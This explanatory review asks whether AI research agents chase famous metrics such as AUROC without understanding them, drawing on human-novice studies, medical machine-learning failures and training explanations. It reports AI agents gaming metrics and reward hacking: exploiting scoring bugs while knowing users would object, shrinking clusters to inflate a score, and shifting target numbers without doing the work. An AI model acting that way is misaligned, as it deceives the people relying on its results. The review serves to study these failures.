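# Do AI research agents chase a field's best-known number without understanding it?

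## Research agents, headline metrics and the claim at issue

A research agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out part or all of a research project. Such agents now tune recommendation systems, reproduce astronomy papers and write machine-learning studies from first idea to finished manuscript. An agent can work in almost any field, so it often works in one whose usual practices are new to it. Like a human newcomer, it may try to raise the number that everyone in the field quotes without knowing when that number means little. If so, teaching an agent the background of a field before it starts should improve its conclusions. Few studies have tested either idea directly.

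### What a research agent does

An agent's base model is the trained language model inside it. Developers add a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that let the model search the literature, run programs, read the results and try again. An agent's trace is the full record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasoning, and it is usually where anyone who wants to know why the agent did something has to start.

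*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that goes through the whole sequence. The user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a reason it would be interesting and a plan of experiments. It searches the Semantic Scholar database and drops ideas that are too close to published work. Then it writes and runs code, carrying the best attempt at each stage forward to the next, and takes notes after every experiment in the style of a laboratory journal. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a conference-paper template section by section, with 20 rounds of literature queries for the citations. A separate component reviews the result. Lu and colleagues picked three finished papers by hand and submitted them to a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored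 above the average acceptance threshold. The base models dated from 2025 and earlier, so the result is a poor guide to the quality of agents' papers in late 2026, but the order of work has changed little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists nearly identical steps for people building their own agent, and adds that the agent must detect failed experiments and retry them.

Somebody has to decide what the experiments in this sequence will measure, which attempt counts as the best one and which result goes into the abstract. Sometimes the people who set the task decide in advance and tell the agent which number to improve. That number is an assigned metric. AutoResearch, a 630-line script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses one. A language model edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the change if one score on held-out data has improved. A chosen metric is a number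 the agent itself picked to pursue or report. The comparison with human newcomers is about chosen metrics, since a newcomer picks the famous number unprompted, but much of the available evidence is about assigned metrics, which are far easier to score.

### How a well-known number misleads an outsider

A headline metric is the number most often used to report and compare results in a field. In medical prediction it is usually AUROC (also called the C statistic), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Risk prediction models for cancer therapy related cardiac dysfunction*, a systematic review, found that AUROC was reported for 48 of 51 models, but any measure of calibration for only 14. Calibration is how well the risks a model predicts match the observed frequencies.

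Accuracy, an even more familiar number, gives the simplest example of the problem. If 100 out of 10,000 people are ill, a test that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the ill people. A real test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the ill) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of the healthy) finds 90 of the 100 ill people and raises 990 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy ones. Its accuracy is only 90%, and just 8.3% of its 1,080 alarms are correct.

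| Test | Ill people, of 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everyone healthy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99% | no alarms | 0.50 |
| 90% sensitive, 90% specific | 100 | 90 | 990 | 90% | 8.3% | 0.90 |
| The same test, commoner disease | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 90% | 50% | 0.90 |

An outsider who compared the tests by accuracy would prefer the useless one. Accuracy can mislead in real research too. When Lu and colleagues checked their automated reviewer against real conference decisions from 2017 to 2024, its accuracy was 0.65, the same as that of a reviewer that rejects every paper. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which the automated reviewer scored 0.69 and blanket rejection scored 0.50.

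AUROC avoids that problem, as the first row of the table shows. But the share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common the disease is, and AUROC does not reflect this. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, quote a real case from the German public health institute. When a rapid coronavirus test has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 2.0% of its alarms are right if 5 people in 10,000 have the infection, and 81.6% are right if 1,000 in 10,000 do. (This example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that study design and the population tested can shift both in practice.) Somebody who takes "AUROC 0.90" to mean "nine alarms in ten are right" has misread the number.

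Experts disagree about whether to replace AUROC with another metric when a disease is rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, gives a simulated rare condition for which AUROC is 0.95 while average precision is 0.32. Average precision, also known as AUPRC, summarises the share of alarms that are right across all possible alarm thresholds. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, likewise advise radiologists that AUPRC is far more informative when disease is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule. They prove that AUROC equals one minus the plain average of the false-positive rate, taken at thresholds set by the scores of the positive cases. AUPRC uses the same false-positive rates but divides each by the share of all cases scoring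 above the threshold, so mistakes among the highest scores weigh more. The right weighting depends on the use, and someone who fears missed cases should care about mistakes among the low scores, however rare the disease. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) similarly argues that AUPRC is lower because it measures something else, not because AUROC overestimates.

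McDermott and colleagues also used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the origin of the advice to prefer AUPRC. They found that writers often repeat the advice without a citation or credit it to papers that contain no argument for it. An agent that drops AUROC for AUPRC because the disease is rare may therefore be reciting common advice, and a grader who gives marks for the less famous metric would be rewarding recitation too. A grader would want to see domain background, meaning knowledge of what a field measures, how and why it does so, and where its measures fail. Even the right metric does not protect against data leakage, in which a predictive model receives information in testing that it would not have in real use. Leakage inflates the model's score, and researchers have looked for it in agents' work as well.

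### Three claims in one

The claim at issue has three parts: research agents chase a field's best-known number, they don't understand it, and background knowledge would fix the problem. Each part needs separate evidence, because any one could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that agents favour the best-known number. To test it, researchers have to give the agent a real choice between metrics, know which one the field uses most, and preferably make that one a poor choice. If the popular metric is also a good choice, an agent that picks it could be following either popularity or sound judgment. Pareto's *introducing leapbench*, which describes a benchmark of experimental decisions, reports six biology tasks in which the configuration most common in the literature was not the best one. Models found the best configuration more often when the prompt hid the biology than when it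 named it. When they could see the biology, they leaned towards the common choice even against the feedback they were getting. The tasks tested choices of experimental settings rather than metrics, but the same design would work for metrics.

Another claim is that agents favour the number because they misunderstand it. But they may favour it because the instructions named it, because nearly every paper in the training data reports it, or because they expect a reviewer to look for it. If an agent can explain, when asked, why accuracy is misleading for rare diseases but still reports it for one, the agent has failed to apply what it knows. That may need a different fix from a misunderstanding.

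To show that background knowledge corrects the behaviour, researchers have to run the same agent on the same problem with and without the background and compare its conclusions. Better conclusions would not prove that misunderstanding was the cause, since the background might only have reminded the agent of something it already knew. More context also may not help. In Pareto's biology tasks, naming the field made choices worse, although a name gives much less information than an explanation of where the field's measures fail.

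### Fixation, obedience and reward hacking

Metric fixation means pursuing or reporting a number without asking whether it measures what matters in a given case. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* to describe what they saw at Amazon, where agents spent twelve weeks improving parts of a book recommendation system. One agent was tuning a program that sorts books into nested groups, and its main assigned metric rewarded similarity among the books in each group. The agent found that allowing more groups raised the score, but the deeper groups then shrank to single books, which made them perfectly similar by default and useless for browsing. The engineers had to add a constraint and a further metric for usability. They concluded that the agent had treated the metric as ground truth when it was a design choice.

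An agent that is simply following instructions can look fixated on a metric. If an engineer tells an agent to raise a number and it does so by sensible means, the engineer is responsible for any fault in the number. Chandran and colleagues list fixation as "not applicable" to their other agent, whose only target was how often a customer's next purchase appeared among six recommendations. That is fair by their definition, which requires competing criteria. But with only one target, there was no second number by which anyone could have noticed a problem, so the entry is not evidence that this agent had better judgement.

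Reward hacking is raising a score by means that the people who set the task would reject. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI systems and describes two overlapping forms of reward hacking. A system may satisfy the letter of a task but not its purpose, as when a cleaning robot told to minimise visible clutter hides things in the wrong cupboards. Or it may break out of limits that its developers thought were fixed. Ignorance is often a bad explanation for reward hacking by recent language models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code yet showed, when asked, that they knew users would not want this. Explaining what the score means would give such models no new information.

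The line between hacking and fixation is still blurred. Chandran and colleagues call what their agent did with the groups "gaming" as well as fixation, and the outcome alone can't show which it was. Signs in the trace that the agent knew the groups had become useless would point to hacking. Without such signs the question would remain open, because an agent's stated reasoning may be incomplete.

Agents also seem to fail differently depending on whether they are assigned a metric or choose their own. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 100 research tasks, reports that agents often reached a stated goal by swapping in a different metric. On the thirty tasks with an external target, when agents failed, they instead moved the target number without doing the work it was meant to measure. Assigning a metric therefore does not remove the problem, and a failure rate measured with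 assigned metrics may not hold for chosen ones.

### What "unfamiliar" means for a language model

A human newcomer is unfamiliar with a field because they have neither read its papers nor worked in it. A base model has typically been trained on many of those papers but has no experience doing the work. It can use the vocabulary fluently and state the textbook caveats, yet still fail to recognize when one applies.

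*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents reproduced a 2022 astronomy paper on the old stars at the centre of the Milky Way, whose main measure of the stars' spread was about 2.7 kiloparsecs. The 2022 paper left three decisions partly open: which stars to include, which part of the sky to mask, and whether to correct a small known offset in the satellite's distance measurements. Running every combination gave twelve results, from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one, which used the correction, matched the published value. The agents had read the size of the correction in the paper, but they did not connect it with the calculation until the twelve results showed its effect. An experienced astronomer would probably have made the connection at once. The way scientists write may be partly to blame, since Wang and colleagues found that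 11 of 13 other astronomy papers also failed to specify a unique path to their results.

"Give the agent the background" can mean supplying facts the model lacks or making it use facts it already has. The agents in the astronomy case needed the latter. Documents may also be unable to supply tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that experienced workers in a field have but seldom write down. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that language models cannot currently access the part of this knowledge that experts pass on in conversation. Others disagree about what counts as tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites a 2025 argument by Budding that language models can hold it in the form of structure inside the network. A failed briefing would therefore not show that background is useless, because the briefing might have contained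 the wrong kind.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Studies of human novices can show whether newcomers fixate on famous numbers and whether teaching helps. The comparison with agents needs this evidence, but findings about people don't automatically apply to machines. Theory can explain why a language model might tend towards the most common number in its training data, but not how often it does.

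Controlled tests most directly examine the claim that agents favour the best-known number, because the experimenter can change one thing, such as the order of the metrics on a list, and see how the agent's choice changes. However, their tasks are small and artificial. Long optimisation runs are realistic and show what agents do to a number over weeks. Because that number is nearly always assigned, these runs can reveal a failure to question it but not a preference for it. Evaluations across several sciences show where agents do badly, but a low score may come from weak coding or arithmetic as easily as from a misread metric.

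Failure analyses examine the steps agents take. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes one in which researchers annotated every step of 619 chemistry reasoning tasks and found that agents had ignored evidence at least once in 68% of them. Such a count measures how often a fault occurs, but its cause remains open to interpretation. Expert graders can judge what automatic scores miss, including whether a result was worth having, but they are slow and expensive, so the samples are tiny. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) rests on two case studies, in which the agents did the engineering competently but were poor judges of what would make a compelling result. Only experiments that give some agents background knowledge and withhold it from others can test the proposed remedy, and even they need a measure of success other than the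 headline metric.

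## Evidence from human novices and outsiders

Comparing agents to human newcomers assumes that the newcomers chase famous numbers. Psychologists have evidence that beginners tend to do something similar. They respond to the visible features of a problem and miss the principle behind them. Reviews of machine learning in medicine and other sciences also describe what goes wrong when a team lacks half of the expertise required to answer its question. But outsiders have solved problems that a field's own specialists could not, and specialists have also trusted misleading measures, in one case with the result that patients died.

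### How beginners sort physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked both groups to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper. The PhD students made 8.4 categories on average and the undergraduates 8.6. When both groups repeated the task, their second sorts almost matched their first.

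The two groups' categories had little in common. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating objects, and seven paired two about blocks on a slope. Six of the eight PhD students paired problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer, averaging 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

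Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the governing laws varied separately, so that two problems might differ only in the question at the end. A beginner sorted these by their objects, while a physics professor sorted all but one by their laws. The beginner had a category called "Conservation of Energy", but the two problems in it only mentioned energy and actually required conservation of momentum. This is the closest example in these experiments to a misused headline metric, because the beginner knew the name of an important law and applied it where the wording suggested it.

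In another experiment, two experts and two beginners had three minutes to say all they could about labels such as "inclined plane". One beginner talked about the angle, the block and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. An expert began with the two laws that might apply and the conditions for using each. Domain background includes knowing which laws might apply and when. When eight beginners and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the beginners circled nearly all the words that the graduate students did, so the beginners' trouble was not that they overlooked information.

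These experiments were small, and some findings rest on two people per group. Later work has also made the contrast between experts and novices less sharp. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mainly on principles but still did worse when surface similarities interfered. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting with three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and found a large overlap between introductory and graduate students.

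A bigger gap between this evidence and the claim about metrics is that fame played no part in the undergraduates' choice of a slope, which is just a conspicuous feature of a problem. AUROC is both conspicuous and famous in medical prediction, so a newcomer might report it for either reason. The physics experiments support only the explanation that newcomers respond to what is conspicuous.

### Machine-learning researchers in medicine

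The coronavirus pandemic drew many machine-learning researchers into medicine at short notice. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) describes two large reviews of the tools that they and others built. The epidemiologist Laure Wynants and colleagues examined 232 algorithms for diagnosing patients or predicting how ill they would become. They judged none fit for clinical use and only two promising enough for further testing. Derek Driggs, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, and colleagues looked at 415 published tools for reading chest X-rays and CT scans and also found none fit for use.

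Only about 60 of those 415 papers gave enough detail for a full review. Roughly a quarter of the 60 took their comparison images from the same public collection of pneumonia scans, which came from children aged one to five. The covid patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Other models learned to recognise the typeface that a hospital used on its labels. Maguolo and colleagues found that even with the lungs removed from the images, a model could tell which collection an image came from with an AUROC of at least 0.92, so a team that looked only at the score would not have noticed the problem.

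A radiologist would probably have noticed the children in the data. MIT Technology Review reports that some of the people who built these tools were AI researchers who lacked the medical expertise to spot flaws in the data, while others were medical researchers who lacked the mathematical skills to compensate for those flaws. The totals do not separate the two kinds of team. Everyone was also working in a hurry with poor data, so inexperience does not fully explain the failures.

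Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes an audit of hundreds of models by two medical students who were also working towards doctorates in computer science. They helped to expose the problem by asking whether the models were detecting disease or irrelevant marks such as arrows. Asking this question about what the score measures takes some knowledge of both X-rays and machine learning.

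### Leakage in other sciences

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects 22 papers that reported errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields. All 22 reported data leakage, and together they identified 294 affected studies. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. It includes the review by Driggs and colleagues, listed under its first author, Roberts, and counts leakage in 16 of the 62 studies they reviewed in full. The list is evidence that leakage is widespread, but it can't be used to estimate the rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that had found errors.

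Some leaks are visible only to people who know the subject. One model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether a patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure. Somebody who did not recognise the names of the drugs would think this was an excellent predictor.

Specialists in the subject miss other leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil war that had shared their full code and data. They found leakage in four, the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC in the fourth. All four had passed peer review at leading journals of political science and international relations.

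Another of the 12 papers reported an AUROC of 0.85 for a model tested on data with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and found that the model was not significantly better than the simpler models it was meant to outperform. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without giving a significance test or estimate of uncertainty. The researchers ranked models by a number without checking whether it was precise enough to rank them, which comes close to metric fixation.

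The survey has much less evidence about which metric people choose. Only four of its 22 papers reported a badly chosen one, such as accuracy when one outcome is rare. Leakage also differs from fixation, since a fixated researcher may have a correct score for the wrong question. Kapoor and Narayanan list inadequate expertise among the causes, but like MIT Technology Review, they see it both in subject specialists new to machine learning and in machine-learning specialists new to the subject.

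### The case against trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) gives a philosophical account of why outsiders go wrong. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgment in another without the competence to do so. Ballantyne's best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne says expertise requires enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many modern questions are "hybridized", meaning a good answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. Whether a model can diagnose covid from an X-ray is one such question.

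Ballantyne argues that people who know they lack the other field's evidence or skills have a reason to be less confident in their answer. They can avoid this conclusion if the other field has nothing relevant to offer, if their own evidence already settles the matter, or if their skills transfer. He thinks people can seldom justify any of these defences. For example, if the evidence really settled the matter, it would be odd for specialists to still be arguing about it.

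His case against the transfer of skills draws on psychology. In one study, experimenters slipped an absurd question into a set of ordinary arithmetic problems: a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? About three quarters of the middle-school students gave a number. One who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you do in problems like this. A researcher who computes AUROC because that is what people do with a medical model reasons the same way. The children, however, were not new to mathematics lessons and had picked up the habit there.

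Ballantyne also describes an experiment that favours teaching background first. Boys fired BB guns at an underwater target, which was not where it appeared to be, because water bends light. The experimenters explained refraction to only some of them. When they then changed the target's depth, the boys who had heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit it. The explanation helped because the boys had a chance to practise with it and the new task was very similar to the old one. Ballantyne notes that researchers are much more pessimistic about transfer between distant tasks.

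Trespassers also tend not to notice their mistakes, he argues, because they lack the knowledge they would need to see them. He recommends working with someone from the other field. His argument is about how confident outsiders should be. It doesn't measure how often they are wrong, and Pauling is a memorable example because he was so wrong.

Levy and Varley are more permissive in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know how to defer and to whom. This advice is tricky to apply to metrics, because an outsider who defers to a field's usual practice will report its headline metric, and will learn when specialists distrust that metric only by following the field's arguments.

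### Outsiders who solved the problem

In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied a setting in which distance from a field seemed to help. InnoCentive posted 166 scientific problems from the laboratories of 26 firms, most of which had already tried to solve them internally. Anyone could register and compete for the prizes. Of the 14,659 people who downloaded at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted solutions, and the firms declared 49 of the problems solved.

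Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the problem was from their own expertise. They estimated that each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. They attribute this to outsiders bringing different methods and not sharing the assumptions that left specialists stuck.

The effect is modest and not very robust. It comes from 320 completed surveys, only 39 of them from winners, and it was no longer statistically significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded people who had worked in teams. Entrants chose problems they thought they could solve, and firms posted problems that insiders had already failed to solve, so the contest may have favoured unusual approaches. Most winners also knew something of the existing work, since 72.5% of them built at least partly on existing solutions.

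But the contest also differed from the covid research in who decided what counted as success. The firms' own scientists wrote the criteria with InnoCentive and then judged the entries, so an outsider could win with a clever piece of physics without knowing how chemists measure a good result. In this report's terms, the solvers had an assigned metric, set by people who knew the field, so their success doesn't show whether outsiders would choose a good metric themselves.

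### A measure that specialists trusted

Specialists can be wrong about their own measures. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many cardiologists therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and took having fewer of them as a sign that the treatment was working. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths.

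The doctors who ran CAST first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues published the final results, which covered an average follow-up of ten months, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
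|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo, even though the drugs had reduced the extra beats that doctors were monitoring. Those beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it.

Lack of background does not explain this mistake. A newcomer who had carefully read the cardiology of the early 1980s would have found good reasons to trust the measure, and a briefing written then might well have contained the same error. But specialists were also the ones who thought the assumption needed testing and knew that the test had to count deaths.

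Experienced researchers can also fixate on a single number as a group. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that fields share datasets and agree on metrics, because this prevents many errors. But they warn that communities that do this sometimes pursue one accuracy score and neglect everything else that matters scientifically. Researchers in these communities know the metric well, and the leaderboard gives them a reason to keep raising it.

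### What could carry over to a language model

None of these studies offered newcomers several metrics, recorded which one they picked, and compared their choices with those of specialists. The physics experiments therefore make it plausible that novices chase the famous number, but don't establish it. The idea that novices do this more than specialists has even less support, given what happened in cardiology and political science.

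The response to surface features is the part of the analogy most worth testing in agents. The words "predict" and "patients" in a task might prompt an agent to use AUROC, much as the word "energy" prompted the wrong law. Researchers could test this with the design that Chi and colleagues used for their second set of problems, keeping a task's description almost the same while changing which metric suits it. Asking an agent to explain the metrics would be a weaker test, because a base model may be able to state the conditions for using a metric without using it properly, even though the two abilities went together in people.

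The advantage Jeppesen and Lakhani found may not carry over to AI agents at all. They credit outsiders with freedom from the field's assumptions, but a base model has usually been trained on the papers that contain those assumptions. An agent could therefore have a specialist's habits as well as a beginner's lack of practice.

The division of labour at InnoCentive would be easier to copy. People who know a field could define success and judge the results, while the agent looks for a method. The agent would not have to choose a metric, but any mistake in the metric it was given would affect its work, as such a mistake affected patients' treatment when doctors aimed to suppress extra heartbeats.

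## Reasons a language model might favour a field's best-known number

People may pick a famous number because it is conspicuous, but a language model could pick it because of its training. The papers it learns from mention some metrics far more often than others and leave out much of what went wrong in the research. Developers then train the model on answers that people prefer, which may push it towards conventional ones. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that these gaps and preferences are among the reasons agents can't yet do natural science on their own. Each explanation predicts something different about when an agent will choose the best-known metric.

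### Repetition in the literature

Developers build a base model by training it to predict the next piece of text. Papers on medical prediction usually name AUROC or the C statistic as their measure of performance, so training makes the model more likely to produce those terms in that context. A language model that matched the reporting rates in the review of heart-damage models mentioned earlier would report AUROC 94% of the time and calibration 27%. A model that always chose the more common option for each measure would always report AUROC and never report calibration.

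This explanation assumes that an agent chooses what to measure much as if it were completing a typical paper. But a base model's predictions depend on all the text before them. If papers on rare diseases tend to use a different metric, mentioning a rare disease in the prompt should make the model more likely to predict that metric.

Language models seem to favour famous papers. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found that medium-sized models retain a good deal about the literature but tend to lose papers that had little exposure. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, hid the citation sentences in 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to fill the gaps with real references. The models' choices had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices. These figures may overstate the bias, because Liu and colleagues dropped references they couldn't match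 to a real paper, and models may garble obscure titles more often than famous ones.

An experiment in finance comes closer to the choice of a metric. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5.2 the same instructions that 164 human teams had received to test six hypotheses about trading in European share-index futures. To test whether the market had become more efficient, for instance, a team first had to decide how to measure efficiency. The agent's analyses varied less than the human ones. But its habits were not simply the most popular human choices, since it almost never used daily data, though the human teams often did. Software may also shape such habits. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that its agent's choice of statistical model followed the popular library in each programming language.

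Researchers could test the frequency explanation directly by training small models on texts that differ only in how often each metric appears. If the models' choices did not follow those frequencies, the explanation would be wrong. With existing models, researchers could keep the data the same and change only the field named in the prompt. If the explanation is right, the agent should switch to the new field's usual metric. Pareto's biology tasks, in which models chose worse settings when the prompt named the biology, fit this prediction.

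### What papers leave out

Scientific papers report conclusions and successes. Bisht and colleagues argue that these papers omit tacit knowledge and failed attempts, so a model trained on them can't learn when to doubt a result. In battery research, the missing knowledge includes which published recipes tend to produce impurities and which materials several groups have tried and abandoned. An agent couldn't find this information by searching the literature, because nobody has published it.

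A lack of failures in the training data does harm some predictive models. Bisht and colleagues cite work by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues on predicting the results of chemical reactions. The correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.78 to 0.49 when the training data had the same mix of outcomes as published papers, which mostly report successes. Those models only predicted reactions, though, and didn't have to choose a metric.

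Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. Every model predicted no effect or no difference less often than the scientists had. Bao and colleagues think the most likely reason is that scientists seldom publish such findings. Later training on people's preferences could also produce this pattern, if people prefer answers that predict an effect.

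The finance agent, too, rarely removed outliers or excluded trading around the market's opening and closing, though some human teams did. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers often make such choices in their code without explaining them in the paper. Huang's team doesn't judge whether the agent was wrong to skip these steps.

A lack of published criticism is a poor explanation for why a model might favour a metric such as AUROC or accuracy. More than 70 experts worked on *Metrics reloaded*, which catalogues ways that popular metrics mislead. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) repeats the warning that accuracy misleads when a condition is rare. A base model has probably been trained on many such warnings but may still under-use them. In the citation experiment, Liu and colleagues found that 19% of human citations disputed or contrasted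 with the cited work, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% of the models' citations.

If agents favour a field's best-known number because of gaps in the written record, they should notice its documented flaws and miss the undocumented ones. Records of failed experiments should also help them more than another textbook would. If an agent missed both kinds of flaw equally often, its behaviour would need a different explanation.

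### Training towards agreement

Developers usually train a base model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They may then ask people or another model to choose between pairs of answers, and train the model to produce the kind chosen (preference training). Bisht and colleagues argue that people prefer answers that are familiar and match their own beliefs, so preference training moves a model towards consensus. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who identify this preference for typical text as a root cause of repetitive output.

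Preference training can even exaggerate a majority view that developers have measured perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces this to a penalty that stops the model from moving too far from its starting point. In the standard mathematical treatment, the final odds of answer A over answer B are

final odds = starting odds × (human preference odds)^(1/β),

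where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts by choosing AUROC over calibration 80% of the time, which is odds of 4, and 70% of people prefer the answer with AUROC, which is odds of 2.33. With β at 1, the final odds are 9.3, so the model chooses AUROC 90% of the time, more often than either the people or the original model. Halving β raises this to 96%.

Experiments suggest that preference training is only part of the cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They gave each copy the same prompts and measured how much its 16 answers to each prompt differed in meaning. In the version trained for step-by-step reasoning, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity and preference training only 4%. In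 the version trained for general instructions, the losses were 38% and 23%. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, kept 93% of that diversity on average. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that an earlier model in the family lost diversity at every stage, so preference training probably contributes.

A model's answers can also become less varied because they have improved. On one set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attributed 38% of the lost diversity to correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest to the removal of wrong answers. To show that consensus causes metric fixation, researchers would need to find that a model offers a wider range of metrics before preference training than after it, and that the training moves it towards the headline metric even where that metric is a bad choice. If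 the training moved it towards whichever metric suited the task, its choice of metrics would have improved.

### The McNamara fallacy and the solid-state battery

Bisht and colleagues also argue that AI distorts science before an agent starts work, when people decide which problem to give it. They accuse AI-driven science of the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, ignores the rest, assumes that the rest is unimportant and finally denies that it exists. Machine learning encourages this because it needs a numerical target and usually a lot of data.

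They cite as evidence Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption shrank the range of topics by 4.63%. This supports the claim that AI narrows science, but it concerns scientists' choice of topics and doesn't show which metric an agent would choose.

Their main example is the search for a solid electrolyte. In a lithium battery, ions travel between two electrodes through an electrolyte. This is usually a liquid, which researchers want to replace with a solid. Ionic conductivity measures how easily ions pass through the material. Researchers can estimate it by simulation, so a computer can search for materials with higher values. But a highly conductive material is no use if it breaks down where it touches the electrodes (poor interfacial stability) or if factories can't produce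 it in volume.

The predicted conductivity may also be wrong. An experienced researcher would check whether it depends on the simulation's assumptions about the forces between atoms. A real sample usually consists of many small crystals, and the boundaries between them slow the ions down. Heating the material during manufacture can create unwanted compounds, and lithium metal filaments can grow into it. A simulation of a perfect crystal would miss these problems. Conductivity is the headline metric here, and the checks require domain background, some of it tacit.

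Bisht and colleagues use the battery as an illustration. They did not test which property agents would choose to improve when given the problem. MatterGen, the system they discuss, generates materials to fit whatever property its users specify.

GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures using a computable measure of stability. When Cheetham and Seshadri evaluated its proposals, the overwhelming majority failed on novelty, practical usefulness or whether they could be made. This is good evidence that a computable target can leave out most of what matters. But GNoME is not a language model, and people chose its target.

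### The hypothesis hivemind experiment

Bisht and colleagues tested for consensus among 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, using 50 workshop papers on materials science and 52 papers from *PLOS Biology*. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and inferred the hypothesis behind them. This task has a definite answer, so the models should agree. In the other, they read the full paper and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond it. Bisht and colleagues expected much more variety in this second task. Each model did each task ten times per paper, and together the models produced 24,480 hypotheses.

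Bisht and colleagues used a separate model to convert every hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Papers | Task | Similarity within one model | Similarity between providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science | Recover the hypothesis | 0.86 | 0.77 |
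| Materials science | Propose a new one | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Biology | Recover the hypothesis | 0.88 | 0.81 |
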